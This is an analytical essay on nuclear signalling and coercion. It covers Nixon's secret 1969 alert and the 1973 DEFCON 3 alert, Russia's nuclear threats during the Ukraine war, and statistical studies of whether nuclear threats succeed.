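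Kissinger's staff worked on a plan to carry out that threat by mining and bombing North Vietnam, and one September draft included nuclear strikes on mountain passes into Laos. Nixon called off the attack in October. Large antiwar demonstrations were planned for mid-October and mid-November, and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, argued that bombing would not be decisive. Nixon ordered a nuclear alert instead, partly to seem irrational enough to go further.

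On 9 October General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned that the White House wanted to convince the Soviet Union that America was preparing for any eventuality around 1 November. Two days later Laird sent Nixon the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), an outline of actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". The planners ruled out anything that needed extra money, consultation with allies or a change of DEFCON.

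Strategic Air Command halted its training flights on 13 October and put as many bombers as it could on ground alert. Other commands followed on 15 October, and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean cut its radio traffic to suggest that something unusual was happening. Wheeler later told commanders to keep as many missile submarines at sea as possible. The destroyer *Orleck* trailed a Soviet merchant ship, the *Svirsk*, and filmed her crew with a small drone. From 27 to 30 October, nuclear-armed B-52 bombers circled over eastern Alaska in an operation called Giant Lance.

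Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to see the October 1969 alert without the American public or the allies noticing. Open preparations for a confrontation would have given the antiwar movement a new cause in the weeks when he least wanted one. Press officers were allowed to say only that the armed forces were testing their readiness. The commanders did not know the operation's purpose, though officers at Strategic Air Command guessed that it concerned Vietnam. The mass media did not report the alert until the early 1980s.

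### What Moscow noticed in 1969

The original plan was to continue the stand-down until American intelligence showed that the Soviets had noticed it, but to end it by 25 October at the latest. On 20 October Laird's staff were still asking whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his briefing papers. On 22 October Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there.

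American intelligence found little other sign of a Soviet reaction. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), written on 27 October, lists only one activity as clearly related to the tests, and censors have blacked out what it was. Two Soviet missile ships had turned back in the Red Sea on 21 October, but the CIA linked this to a coup in Somalia that day as well as to the American ships nearby. Soviet analysts would have had the same trouble interpreting American movements, since a NATO exercise in the Aegean and a crisis in Lebanon were also going on. The CIA saw no nationwide Soviet alert and no mention of the American one in the Soviet press or in diplomacy.

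*Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969), written a day later by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, reported normal activity in the Soviet missile, air defence and ground forces. At sea, a Soviet warship was shadowing two American destroyers in the Sea of Japan, and a spy ship had left its post off the Scottish base of Holy Loch, apparently to follow the American carrier *Yorktown*. Soviet sailors therefore saw American ships behaving unusually, but that doesn't mean anyone in Moscow saw a worldwide nuclear alert or connected it with Vietnam.

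On 17 October Kissinger told H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, that the Soviet ambassador's request to see Nixon might be the "big break" on Vietnam, but no concession followed. Burr and Kimball found no sign in Soviet memoirs that Moscow knew about the alert, and they are certain that it changed neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in the Paris peace talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* gives three possible explanations for this: the Soviets did not notice, did not care, or had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon supposed. The surviving evidence does not show which is correct.

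The purpose of the 1969 alert is in some doubt. State Department historians had the whole classified record when they edited the official documents, and they reported "no definitive explanation" for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Another theory is that the alert was related to Soviet threats to China, but the Vietnam explanation is much better supported, given the 1 November date in Wheeler's instructions and Kissinger's remark to Haldeman that he was trying to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. If historians who can read the American files still disagree, Soviet officers observing radio silence and grounded bombers had little chance of working out what Nixon wanted.

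### DEFCON 3 in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union backed the Arab states, and the United States backed Israel. After Israel recovered and went on the offensive, the superpowers arranged a ceasefire, which soon broke down. Kissinger had secretly let the Israelis know that they could keep advancing after the ceasefire deadline, as the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) reports. Israeli troops then encircled an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. Washington had therefore helped cause the crisis that its nuclear alert was meant to contain.

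On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon demanding that Israel be restrained and warning that Moscow was considering unilateral military action. Kissinger was now secretary of state as well as national security adviser. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, he tried to reach the president at 9:50 that evening, but the White House chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told him that Nixon had gone to bed. Nixon was then deep in the Watergate scandal. Around midnight Kissinger, Haig, the defense secretary James Schlesinger and a few other officials raised the alert to DEFCON 3 in the president's name.

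Officials probably had reasons besides the letter. American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship bound for Egypt that it believed was carrying nuclear weapons, according to CIA briefings described by the Jewish news agency JTA. *The United States' Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled* (Acton and Blanchette, 2019) attributes much of the danger that night to an unreliable radiation detector. If this is right, officials raised the readiness of American nuclear forces partly because of a reading that may have been wrong.

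It is uncertain how quickly Soviet intelligence detected the alert, but this can't have mattered much because the press soon reported it. Records collected by the National Security Archive show that America's NATO allies learned of the alert too late to have any say, and complained. Washington accompanied the military signal with a written reply to Brezhnev's letter, sent early on 25 October and again in Nixon's name, that rejected any unilateral Soviet move.

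### Whether the 1973 alert changed Soviet behaviour

The simplest reading is that the alert worked. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) reports that the Soviets backed down and that Israel and its enemies agreed to a ceasefire the next day. The Soviet Union sent no army to Egypt and accepted a United Nations force without American or Soviet troops.

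The 1973 alert succeeded only if Brezhnev would otherwise have sent troops. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein interviewed Soviet and American officials about the crises of 1962 and 1973. By their account in *We All Lost the Cold War*, the Politburo had not intended to fight in Egypt and simply decided not to respond to the American alert. They conclude that deterrence prolonged the superpowers' conflict.

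The historian Sergey Radchenko found in Soviet documents that Brezhnev had asked the Politburo in October 1973 to consider further measures, such as stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv or allowing Egypt to strike deep inside Israel. Even so, Radchenko's *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) attributes Soviet conduct to "bad crisis management" and not to a plan to undermine American influence. Brezhnev seems to have been looking for a way to save Egypt's army, and it is unclear how far he would have gone.

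In *Political utility of nuclear weapons*, published in 1982 before most of this evidence existed, the political scientists Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart pointed out that both superpowers took significant military steps in October 1973, although a balance of strategic forces should have made them avoid a confrontation. They also described the crisis as the first time since Cuba that American policymakers had felt the need for such steps. The 1969 test was not yet public, so even these two specialists in military signalling did not know that Nixon had tried to signal by nuclear alert more than a decade earlier.

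Brezhnev also had less reason to intervene on 25 October, whatever he thought of the alert, because Washington was pressing Israel to spare the trapped Egyptian army and Egypt had dropped its request for Soviet and American troops. The interviews that Lebow and Stein relied on may understate the alert's effect, because former Soviet officials had their pride to protect and were unlikely to admit that it had frightened them. At most, the evidence suggests that the alert may have strengthened an existing reluctance to intervene.

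### What each alert asked of Moscow

In 1973 Brezhnev had said he was considering sending troops, and the alert followed within hours, so Moscow knew what it was about. Washington's demand was deterrent. Brezhnev only had to refrain from sending troops, and he would lose little face because he could say afterwards that he had never meant to.

Nixon's demand in 1969 was compellent, and it had to pass through a third party. For the alert to succeed, Soviet intelligence had to notice it, Soviet leaders had to connect it with Vietnam, they had to be frightened enough to press Hanoi, and Hanoi had to listen. Even if each step had a 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about one time in sixteen. Nixon and Kissinger had made threats about Vietnam through other channels, but they never tied the alert to those threats. In September, for example, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had said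 the train had left the station and was heading down the track.

The wish to be "discernible" but "not threatening" also undercut the plan. Wheeler's planners decided against flying more reconnaissance missions along the Soviet border because of the risk of incidents. This was sensible, but it removed some of the danger that was supposed to worry Moscow. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was dangerous without being effective.

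### What an alert can set off

Much of the danger came from American forces. In January 1968 a B-52 on a nuclear-armed patrol crashed near Thule in Greenland, and its bombs' conventional explosives scattered radioactive material over the ice. Strategic Air Command then stopped flying such patrols routinely, but Giant Lance put nuclear weapons back in the air less than two years later. The Soviets apparently took no comparable risk. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, finds no indication that their bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard.

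The 1973 alert also led to an accident, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, includes in a list of false alarms drawn largely from Scott Sagan's research. Mechanics repairing an alarm at a bomber base in Michigan accidentally set off the whole system, and B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer recalled them. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, remembers the 1973 alert from an underground launch centre. He did not know that the president was asleep when he and his crewmate took out their launch keys and codes and strapped themselves in to wait for the order to fire.

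Unrelated events can also look like parts of one plan. One night during the Suez crisis in 1956, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The aircraft over Turkey were apparently a flock of swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations.

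In 1969 the Pentagon nearly created such a coincidence itself. It had already scheduled High Heels, a yearly exercise in which commanders rehearsed nuclear war. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice order to use nuclear weapons while also seeing grounded bombers and silent fleets. Laird wanted to postpone the readiness test, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon limited High Heels to officials around Washington.

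An alert can provoke matching alerts from both its target and other states. Chinese forces went on alert during the 1969 test. The CIA did not know why, but thought they might be reacting to the Soviets, with whom China was about to open border talks, to the Americans, or to both. A government that raises its readiness to frighten one rival may thus find two nuclear powers preparing for war, possibly against each other.

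Leaders also control the details less than they think. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, commanders fought or ignored some of the 1969 orders and carried out others more vigorously than the White House had asked, to suit their own organisations. Wheeler had invited them to propose additional measures, though they did not know the operation's purpose. An observer in Moscow trying to infer Nixon's intentions would have seen movements that also reflected the preferences of admirals and bomber generals.

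### Standing down, and alerts that last for months

Ending the 1973 alert was fairly easy because Soviet troops had not gone to Egypt. Washington could relax its forces over the following days and treat the matter as closed. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs ended the test on 30 October, two days before the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi, although nobody had conceded anything. If Soviet leaders were following events closely, they saw the United States return to normal just as it was due to carry out its threat. Secrecy spared Nixon public embarrassment, but the Soviet leaders were the only audience that mattered to him, and they were the most likely to have noticed.

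An alert meant to force a concession over several months would be harder to end. The state making the threat needs either a concession or an excuse to stand down, and each week without a concession makes standing down look more like defeat. The target knows this, so it has reason to wait.

The signal would also weaken over time. Strategic Air Command left its land-based missiles out of the 1969 test because they were always on high alert and could not make a "show of force". Bombers kept on alert long enough would stop impressing the rival for the same reason. The threatener would then have to do something new to get the rival's attention, and only two DEFCON levels remain above the one reached in 1973. A long alert also strains the forces, because crews lose their skills if they are grounded and aircraft need repairs if they fly constantly. Strategic Air Command resumed flying on 18 October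 1969, five days after its stand-down began, and grounded its aircraft again a week later.

The risk of accidental war grows the longer an alert lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in a thousand each week. The seventeen-day test in 1969 would then have carried a total risk of about 0.24 per cent, and a year of the same alert would carry about 5 per cent. A target with a critical risk of 1 per cent should give way if it expects the alert to last more than about ten weeks, and hold out if it expects the threatener to end it sooner. The threatener runs the same risk, along with its own crews and allies, and must convince the target that it will keep doing so.

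## Russia's nuclear signalling over Ukraine since 2022

Nixon's alerts ended within weeks, but Russian leaders have invoked nuclear war repeatedly since they invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so this war shows what happens to such pressure over several years. Russia is much weaker than NATO in conventional forces and, according to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, the Kremlin knows it. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, but thought Russia could still limit American pressure by adding nuclear risk.

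Moscow wanted NATO's forces to stay out of the war, which is a deterrent demand. It also wanted Western governments to stop arming Ukraine, which became a compellent demand once deliveries had begun. The American research organisation CNA draws the same distinction in *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024). Moscow could still try to deter the delivery of each new kind of weapon, such as tanks after governments had sent rocket launchers.

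Voice of America, the US state broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks only one episode amounted to an urgent threat. He asks whether a statement came from the person who can order a launch and made a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state had to act at once. He considers a physical step more serious if it is secret, hard to detect and rare, involves nuclear weapons, and is better suited to attacking than to protecting forces. By these tests, a publicised exercise is less alarming than a movement the government tries to hide.

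### The order of February 2022

On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin and the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, attended a filmed exercise of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. On 24 February, Putin warned anyone who interfered in Ukraine of "consequences that you have never faced in your history". Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty", a phrase Western analysts could not match to any level of readiness they knew.

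The order had modest physical effects. Rudolf (2022) reports in *Competition in Risk-Taking* that Russia put more staff in its nuclear command centres, sent submarines to exercise in the Barents Sea and practised the covert movement of mobile missile launchers in Siberia. Observers saw no nuclear weapons being loaded onto aircraft and no movement at the storage sites for shorter-range weapons. The Pentagon still cancelled a routine missile test in case Russia misread it. President Emmanuel Macron sent two more of France's four nuclear-armed submarines to sea, bringing the number there to three. He did not announce the move, but according to Perkovich he meant Russia to detect it.

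In *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Janice Stein doubts that Putin's order was fully what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". She points out that Putin gave up no control over his forces. He used vague language to suggest a danger that his forces had done little to increase.

Researchers in Berlin and Prague coded more than 400 nuclear-related statements and actions by Russia and the West between autumn 2021 and January 2025. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) reports that most of the Russian ones stressed the risk of uncontrolled escalation without explicitly threatening to use nuclear weapons. In *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, Horovitz and Smetana write that this category follows Schelling's logic. They place in it many remarks by Dmitry Medvedev,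 the former president, and by the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, neither of whom could order a launch.

### Keeping NATO's forces out

No NATO government sent its forces to fight Russia in Ukraine. Ukraine asked for a no-fly zone early in the war, and President Joe Biden refused because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other. He said publicly that a direct conflict between the two countries would be "World War III". Washington set up a hotline between the American and Russian militaries to reduce the danger of an accident.

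This is the strongest evidence that nuclear risk helped Russia, but it does not show that the signalling helped. Stein notes that Biden had made avoiding war with Russia one of his three priorities by October 2021, four months before Putin's order. Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads made war dangerous even without Putin's warnings, and the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. Biden had apparently already decided to stay out, though the warnings may have strengthened his resolve.

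Russia kept to a similar limit. It did not attack the convoys carrying arms through NATO countries, although those arms were helping to kill its soldiers. Both sides could see the danger of direct fighting between nuclear powers, and CNA's *US NATO Russian Strategic Stability in Ukraine* (2023) suggests that this made the war's geographical spread easier to deter than its intensification. The line between arming Ukraine and fighting Russia was also clear, so each side could tell at once if the other had crossed it.

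### The autumn of 2022

In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through the Russian lines near Kharkiv and were soon pressing Russian forces around Kherson in the south. On 21 September, Putin announced a mobilisation and promised to use "all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity. "This is not a bluff," he added. On 30 September he annexed four Ukrainian regions, parts of which Ukraine still held, so by Russia's account Ukraine's counter-offensive was now an attack on Russia.

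Rudolf sees this as brinkmanship, and notes that Putin made it harder for himself to accept defeat by annexing the regions and ordering mobilisation. On 1 October Ukraine took the town of Lyman, in one of the annexed regions. Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, publicly urged the use of a low-yield nuclear weapon that day, but Russia did not use one.

American officials were alarmed by intelligence as well as by speeches. In mid-October, intelligence circulated inside the government that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how to use a tactical nuclear weapon, though Putin reportedly did not take part. Perkovich writes that American intelligence agencies told Biden there was up to a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use if Russia's lines failed dramatically and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear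 weapons* (2026), a blog post that draws on Bob Woodward's book *War*, reports that the estimate had risen from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50, and that it concerned the possible destruction of about 30,000 Russian troops near Kherson.

Biden told a fundraising event on 6 October 2022 that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), a study of Russian nuclear rhetoric, opens with the remark. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" of tactical nuclear use in autumn 2022.

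### How Washington answered

The Americans warned Moscow, tried to reassure it, and recruited other governments to add pressure. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly warned of "catastrophic consequences". On 21 October, by Woodward's account, the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider the limits it had observed in Ukraine. Shoigu soon accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. American officials pushed for a visit by international inspectors, who found no evidence for the claim.

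The two countries' top generals, Mark Milley and Valery Gerasimov, discussed the conditions under which Russia would use nuclear weapons. Gerasimov's answers matched the narrow conditions in Russia's published doctrine, which somewhat reassured the Americans. In November Burns met the head of Russian foreign intelligence and warned him about the consequences of nuclear use. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, persuaded China's president, Xi Jinping, to join him in opposing nuclear use, and the G20 governments declared at Bali that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible".

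American officials also indicated that they would respond to a tactical nuclear strike with conventional force, which Stein calls a reversal of long-standing American policy. By threatening a severe but non-nuclear response, Washington tried to deter a Russian strike without committing itself to a nuclear exchange. Analysts disagree about how far it kept its own nuclear forces out of the dispute. Perkovich says that the Biden administration did not gesture towards using nuclear weapons. But Rudolf sees "a kind of nuclear signaling" in B-52 flights near Russia that autumn, without nuclear weapons aboard, and in an exercise in which crews in North Dakota practised loading nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

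On 27 October, Putin said Russia had no need to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and that doing so would make no political or military sense. On 9 November, Russia announced that it would withdraw from the west bank of the Dnipro, including the city of Kherson, which it had annexed six weeks earlier. Its troops escaped across the river, so the collapse American intelligence had feared did not happen.

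### Whether the danger was real

The 50 per cent estimate was conditional on a Russian collapse, a condition that many later accounts leave out. If, for illustration, officials put the chance of a collapse at one in five, the chance of nuclear use would have been about 10 per cent, plus any risk without a collapse. The risk that Russia and NATO shared was of a nuclear war between them, which a strike in Ukraine might not have caused. If a strike had a one-in-five chance of causing one, the shared risk would have been about 2 per cent.

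Nelson and Montgomery (2022), two political scientists, collected outside observers' estimates of the nuclear risk from the time, the highest of which ran from 10 to 25 per cent. They suspected that some analysts had inflated their figures to push policymakers to act. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst, told TWZ (*Nuclear Experts On Chances Of Russia Using Atomic Weapons In Ukraine*) that he had seen no significant shift in the risk since the invasion began, although Russia's setbacks had probably raised it slightly. Other critics thought that Putin had never meant to use a nuclear weapon and that NATO was reacting to a threat it had imagined.

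According to National Security Desk, American officials disagreed about whether the officers in the intercepted conversations were revealing an intention or doing routine contingency work. General staffs plan for many things that their governments never do. Perkovich has heard only vague hints that the intelligence included physical activity around non-strategic weapons. No public evidence settles whether Russian crews were preparing warheads. If they were, the danger that autumn came from more than words. *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn 2026) gives the American estimate as "fifty percent or higher", but still treats important parts of the episode as contested.

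It is uncertain why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022. The American warnings, the objections of China and India, the small military value of a strike against dispersed troops, and Russia's successful retreat from Kherson all weighed against it. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, compared the main theories of why states do not use nuclear weapons and concluded that, without verifiable evidence from Moscow, each can explain the outcome to some degree. The available evidence does not establish either that Putin was bluffing or that US defence secretary Lloyd Austin's phone call stopped him.

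American officials had good reason to take the danger seriously, since the collapse they feared was plausible and they had an unusual intelligence report. But they kept arming Ukraine even when this fear was greatest. In November and December 2022, the United States and its allies supplied advanced surface-to-air missiles and then promised Patriot air-defence batteries.

### Belarus, the 2024 exercises and the Oreshnik strike

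Moscow later turned to physical steps. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. The suspension reduced American inspectors' access to information but put no warheads on alert. In late March he announced that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus, according to *A Timeline of Russia's Nuclear Threats Against the West*, published by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media.

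By June, Stein reported that Russia had moved tactical weapons to Belarus while keeping control of them. Moving warheads and building new storage for them creates some chance of an accident, and Belarus borders three NATO countries. But Russia gained little reach, because it already had nuclear-capable missiles in Kaliningrad, next to Poland. By Perkovich's definitions, the worrying step would be for crews to take warheads out of storage in Belarus, mount them on missiles and disperse the launchers.

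In May 2024 Russia's defence ministry announced exercises with non-strategic nuclear weapons, after Macron had refused to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine and the British foreign secretary had said that Ukraine could fire British weapons into Russia. Missile crews practised collecting warheads, fitting them to missiles and driving to launch positions, and Belarusian forces joined the second stage. The exercises rehearsed the steps that would precede a real strike, so they were a stronger signal than another speech, although the ministry announced them in advance and the crews used dummy warheads. No Western combat troops went to Ukraine, but at the end of May Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons at targets just across the Russian border from Kharkiv.

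In November 2024 Biden went further and let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. On 19 November, the day of the first such strike, Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The new one required only a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, and treated an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Moscow had thus lowered its stated threshold to a point that Ukraine's strikes with American missiles arguably crossed from the first day.

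Two days later, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. Horovitz and Smetana count the first use of such a missile as a nuclear signal made by action, but not Russia's routine launches at Ukraine of the Iskander, which is also nuclear-capable. American early-warning officers could have mistaken the Oreshnik launch for the start of a nuclear attack. Moscow reduced that risk by notifying Washington shortly beforehand through the two countries' channel for missile launches.

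Russia thus showed that it could strike with a missile built for nuclear use, but it took care that nobody would lose control. Brinkmanship as Schelling described it would have left more to chance. Ukraine kept firing American missiles into Russia in the following weeks.

### Arming Ukraine in small steps

Western governments overcame Russia's warnings through salami tactics, expanding military aid in steps that were each too small to justify the response Moscow had threatened. They began with shoulder-fired anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. Rocket artillery followed in 2022, then armoured vehicles and better air defences. In January 2023, Britain, the United States and Germany decided to send modern tanks. In May, Britain supplied Storm Shadow missiles, which could reach Crimea, although Russian officials had warned that an attack there would "ignite judgment day". Biden also agreed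 that month to let Ukrainian pilots train on F-16 fighters.

After each step, officials in Washington watched for a Russian reaction beyond Ukraine, and when they saw only angry statements, they considered the next step. Stein calls this "learning by doing". Biden had also set limits before the invasion and in its first months. He would not send American troops, seek Putin's removal or help Ukraine strike beyond its borders. He gradually loosened the last limit, starting with American officials saying that they would not object if Ukraine hit Russia with Ukrainian weapons.

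A rough calculation shows why gradual arms deliveries were hard for Russia to stop. Suppose that all the Western arms together would do Russia 50 units of harm, and that responding with a nuclear strike would do it 30 through isolation and the risk of wider war. Russia would then do better to strike if that would prevent all the deliveries. But if the arms arrive in ten steps that each do 5 units of harm, no single step is worth a strike. Moscow could declare that it would treat the first delivery as all ten, but its opponents would doubt that it meant this.

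Brinkmanship should work against gradual steps, because a state can meet a small step with a small risk. Russia could have sent aircraft to harass NATO patrols after each weapons delivery to Ukraine, or dispersed a few mobile launchers for as long as shipments continued. But those actions would also have exposed Russia to the risk of war with NATO, the alliance it most wanted to avoid fighting, and issuing a warning was safer. A state that threatened a rival's AI programme would face a similar problem if the programme advanced gradually.

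The donors' method of advancing in small steps also carried a risk. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat quoted by Stein, said that a government doing this "most likely" would not know that it had crossed a red line. Stein feared that officials might infer too much from their successes. Russia's tolerance of tanks in 2023 was weak evidence of what it would tolerate if its army were collapsing.

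### What the warnings delayed

Russia's nuclear threats did not stop the flow of arms to Ukraine, but they probably slowed some deliveries. In March 2022 Poland offered to hand over its Soviet-made fighter aircraft for transfer to Ukraine, and Biden refused. William Schneider of the Hudson Institute, who argues that Russian threats succeeded too well, notes that Biden said the transfer would mean "World War III". Poland and Slovakia sent such aircraft about a year later, and no wider war followed. The nuclear risk from the aircraft had not obviously changed by then, but Western governments had become less afraid of it.

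Some delays in arming Ukraine had practical causes. Ukraine used up shells and missiles faster than Western factories could replace them, and crews needed months of training on new equipment. Stein concludes that these problems would have slowed deliveries even without fear of escalation. But she directly attributes the refusal to supply missiles that could reach deep into Russia to Biden's wish to avoid escalation. Long-range missiles are therefore the clearest case of nuclear risk delaying a weapon, and Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for permission to fire American ones into Russia.

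The delays may have mattered a good deal to Ukraine. Critics argue that caution kept Ukraine from exploiting its successes, particularly once the limits of the war were fairly clear. Stein replies that American restraint may have helped keep Russia from escalating, so the absence of escalation does not prove that restraint was unnecessary. Both arguments depend on what Moscow would have done if faster deliveries had threatened it with defeat, which nobody outside the Kremlin knows.

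### Why the warnings lost force

Repeated warnings lose force because each one that the threatener does not carry out gives the target reason to doubt the next. If Western officials initially saw a 20 per cent chance that Russia was serious about its limits, and thought a serious Russia would respond to a crossing half the time, one crossing without a response should lower their estimate to about 11 per cent. After three it should be about 3 per cent, and after five less than 1 per cent.

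This reasoning holds only if the limits are alike. Russian officials used similar language to warn about tanks, aircraft, Crimea and Russia's existence, which encouraged listeners to treat them alike, but Russia's stakes in them differed greatly. Perkovich compares the result to the boy who cried wolf, because people who have heard many empty threats may not notice a real one. By autumn 2022 Russia had been issuing warnings for seven months, and American officials noticed the change largely because they could listen in on Russian officers. Most other governments had only public statements to judge from.

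It also mattered that Moscow relied mostly on words rather than risky actions, because only then could Putin frighten Western voters without frightening China and India, on which his sanctioned economy depended. In the one period when the danger may have risen substantially, he publicly denied any intention to use nuclear weapons. Russia's signals followed the course of the fighting, and *The Long Shadow*, a study of the war's first 18 months by the Washington research institute CSIS, concluded that the risk of nuclear use would probably rise if Russia suffered serious setbacks again.

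Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russia's nuclear threats constrained Western aid under Biden but have since lost much of their power. He attributes this partly to Donald Trump's different approach to Moscow and partly to showy demonstrations of weapons such as the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, which he says exposed the gap between Russian propaganda and Russian capabilities. In August 2025 Trump responded to Medvedev's nuclear remarks by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Putin offered to keep to New START's limits beyond the treaty's expiry in February 2026, and Perkovich counts this offer as an attempt to relieve fear.

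Other analysts think the danger has grown. Sivitsky and Taranov (2025), in *Russia Transitions to Nuclear Intimidation*, contend that Russia has moved from defensive deterrence towards a posture that includes limited nuclear strikes meant to make Western governments fear uncontrolled escalation. The blog National Security Desk warned in June 2026 that a threat to Putin's hold on power could create a worse crisis than that of 2022. Russia's behaviour so far gives this forecast only modest support. But although Western governments have learned how Russia reacts to arms deliveries, they have not yet seen how Putin would react to losing Crimea or facing the fall of his regime.

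## What comparisons of many nuclear threats show

No single crisis can show whether nuclear threats generally work, because there is always another possible explanation for the outcome. Khrushchev faced an invasion force as well as an alert, and Western governments had practical reasons for arming Ukraine slowly. Political scientists have therefore compared many crises at once. Two such comparisons, published in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization*, seemed to contradict each other. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing concessions. Matthew Kroenig found that when two nuclear-armed states confront each other, the one with the larger arsenal is much more likely to get its way.

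### Threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They reasoned that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons rarely help with either, because a strike may destroy the disputed territory and would bring sanctions and isolation on the state that launched it.

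They tested the claim on the threats collected in Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011). The collection covers 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops. Several states made some of the demands jointly, so the episodes yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser excluded raids and wars without a demand, as well as demands by states already at war. He included challengers without nuclear weapons, which provide a baseline that a list of nuclear crises alone would lack.

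In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force. The ultimatum to Iraq over Kuwait failed by this rule, although the American-led coalition won the war that followed.

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and other challengers 32 per cent. Where only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent in all other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann then used a statistical model to account for the conventional balance, the stakes, the two states' history of conflict and any show of force. A challenger's estimated chance of success was 29 per cent with nuclear weapons and 41 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They got similar results when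 they compared arsenal sizes, when they excluded cases before 1945, and when they relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and fewer than 100 deaths on the target's side.

The chapter counts only 49 nuclear challengers, though its lists contain ten successes and 41 failures, a total of 51. If the ten successes in 49 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 11 to 34 per cent, which includes the non-nuclear rate. But three of the ten come from one episode in 1994, when the United States, Britain and France made the Bosnian Serbs withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo, so they are not independent. The data therefore show no sign of a large general advantage for nuclear states, but they can't rule out a small one.

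Sechser and Fuhrmann also checked whether nuclear states take more risks. Nuclear challengers made a show of force in 78 per cent of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74 per cent. This is weak evidence about nuclear brinkmanship because the measure includes ordinary troop mobilisations. More tellingly, they found significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two of the failed cases, the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969 and the Indian-Pakistani crisis of 2001–02. They argue that leaders prefer to keep control and so seldom make the kind of threat that Schelling described. If so, the low success rate mostly measures the effect of *having* nuclear weapons, and there are few cases of leaders deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war.

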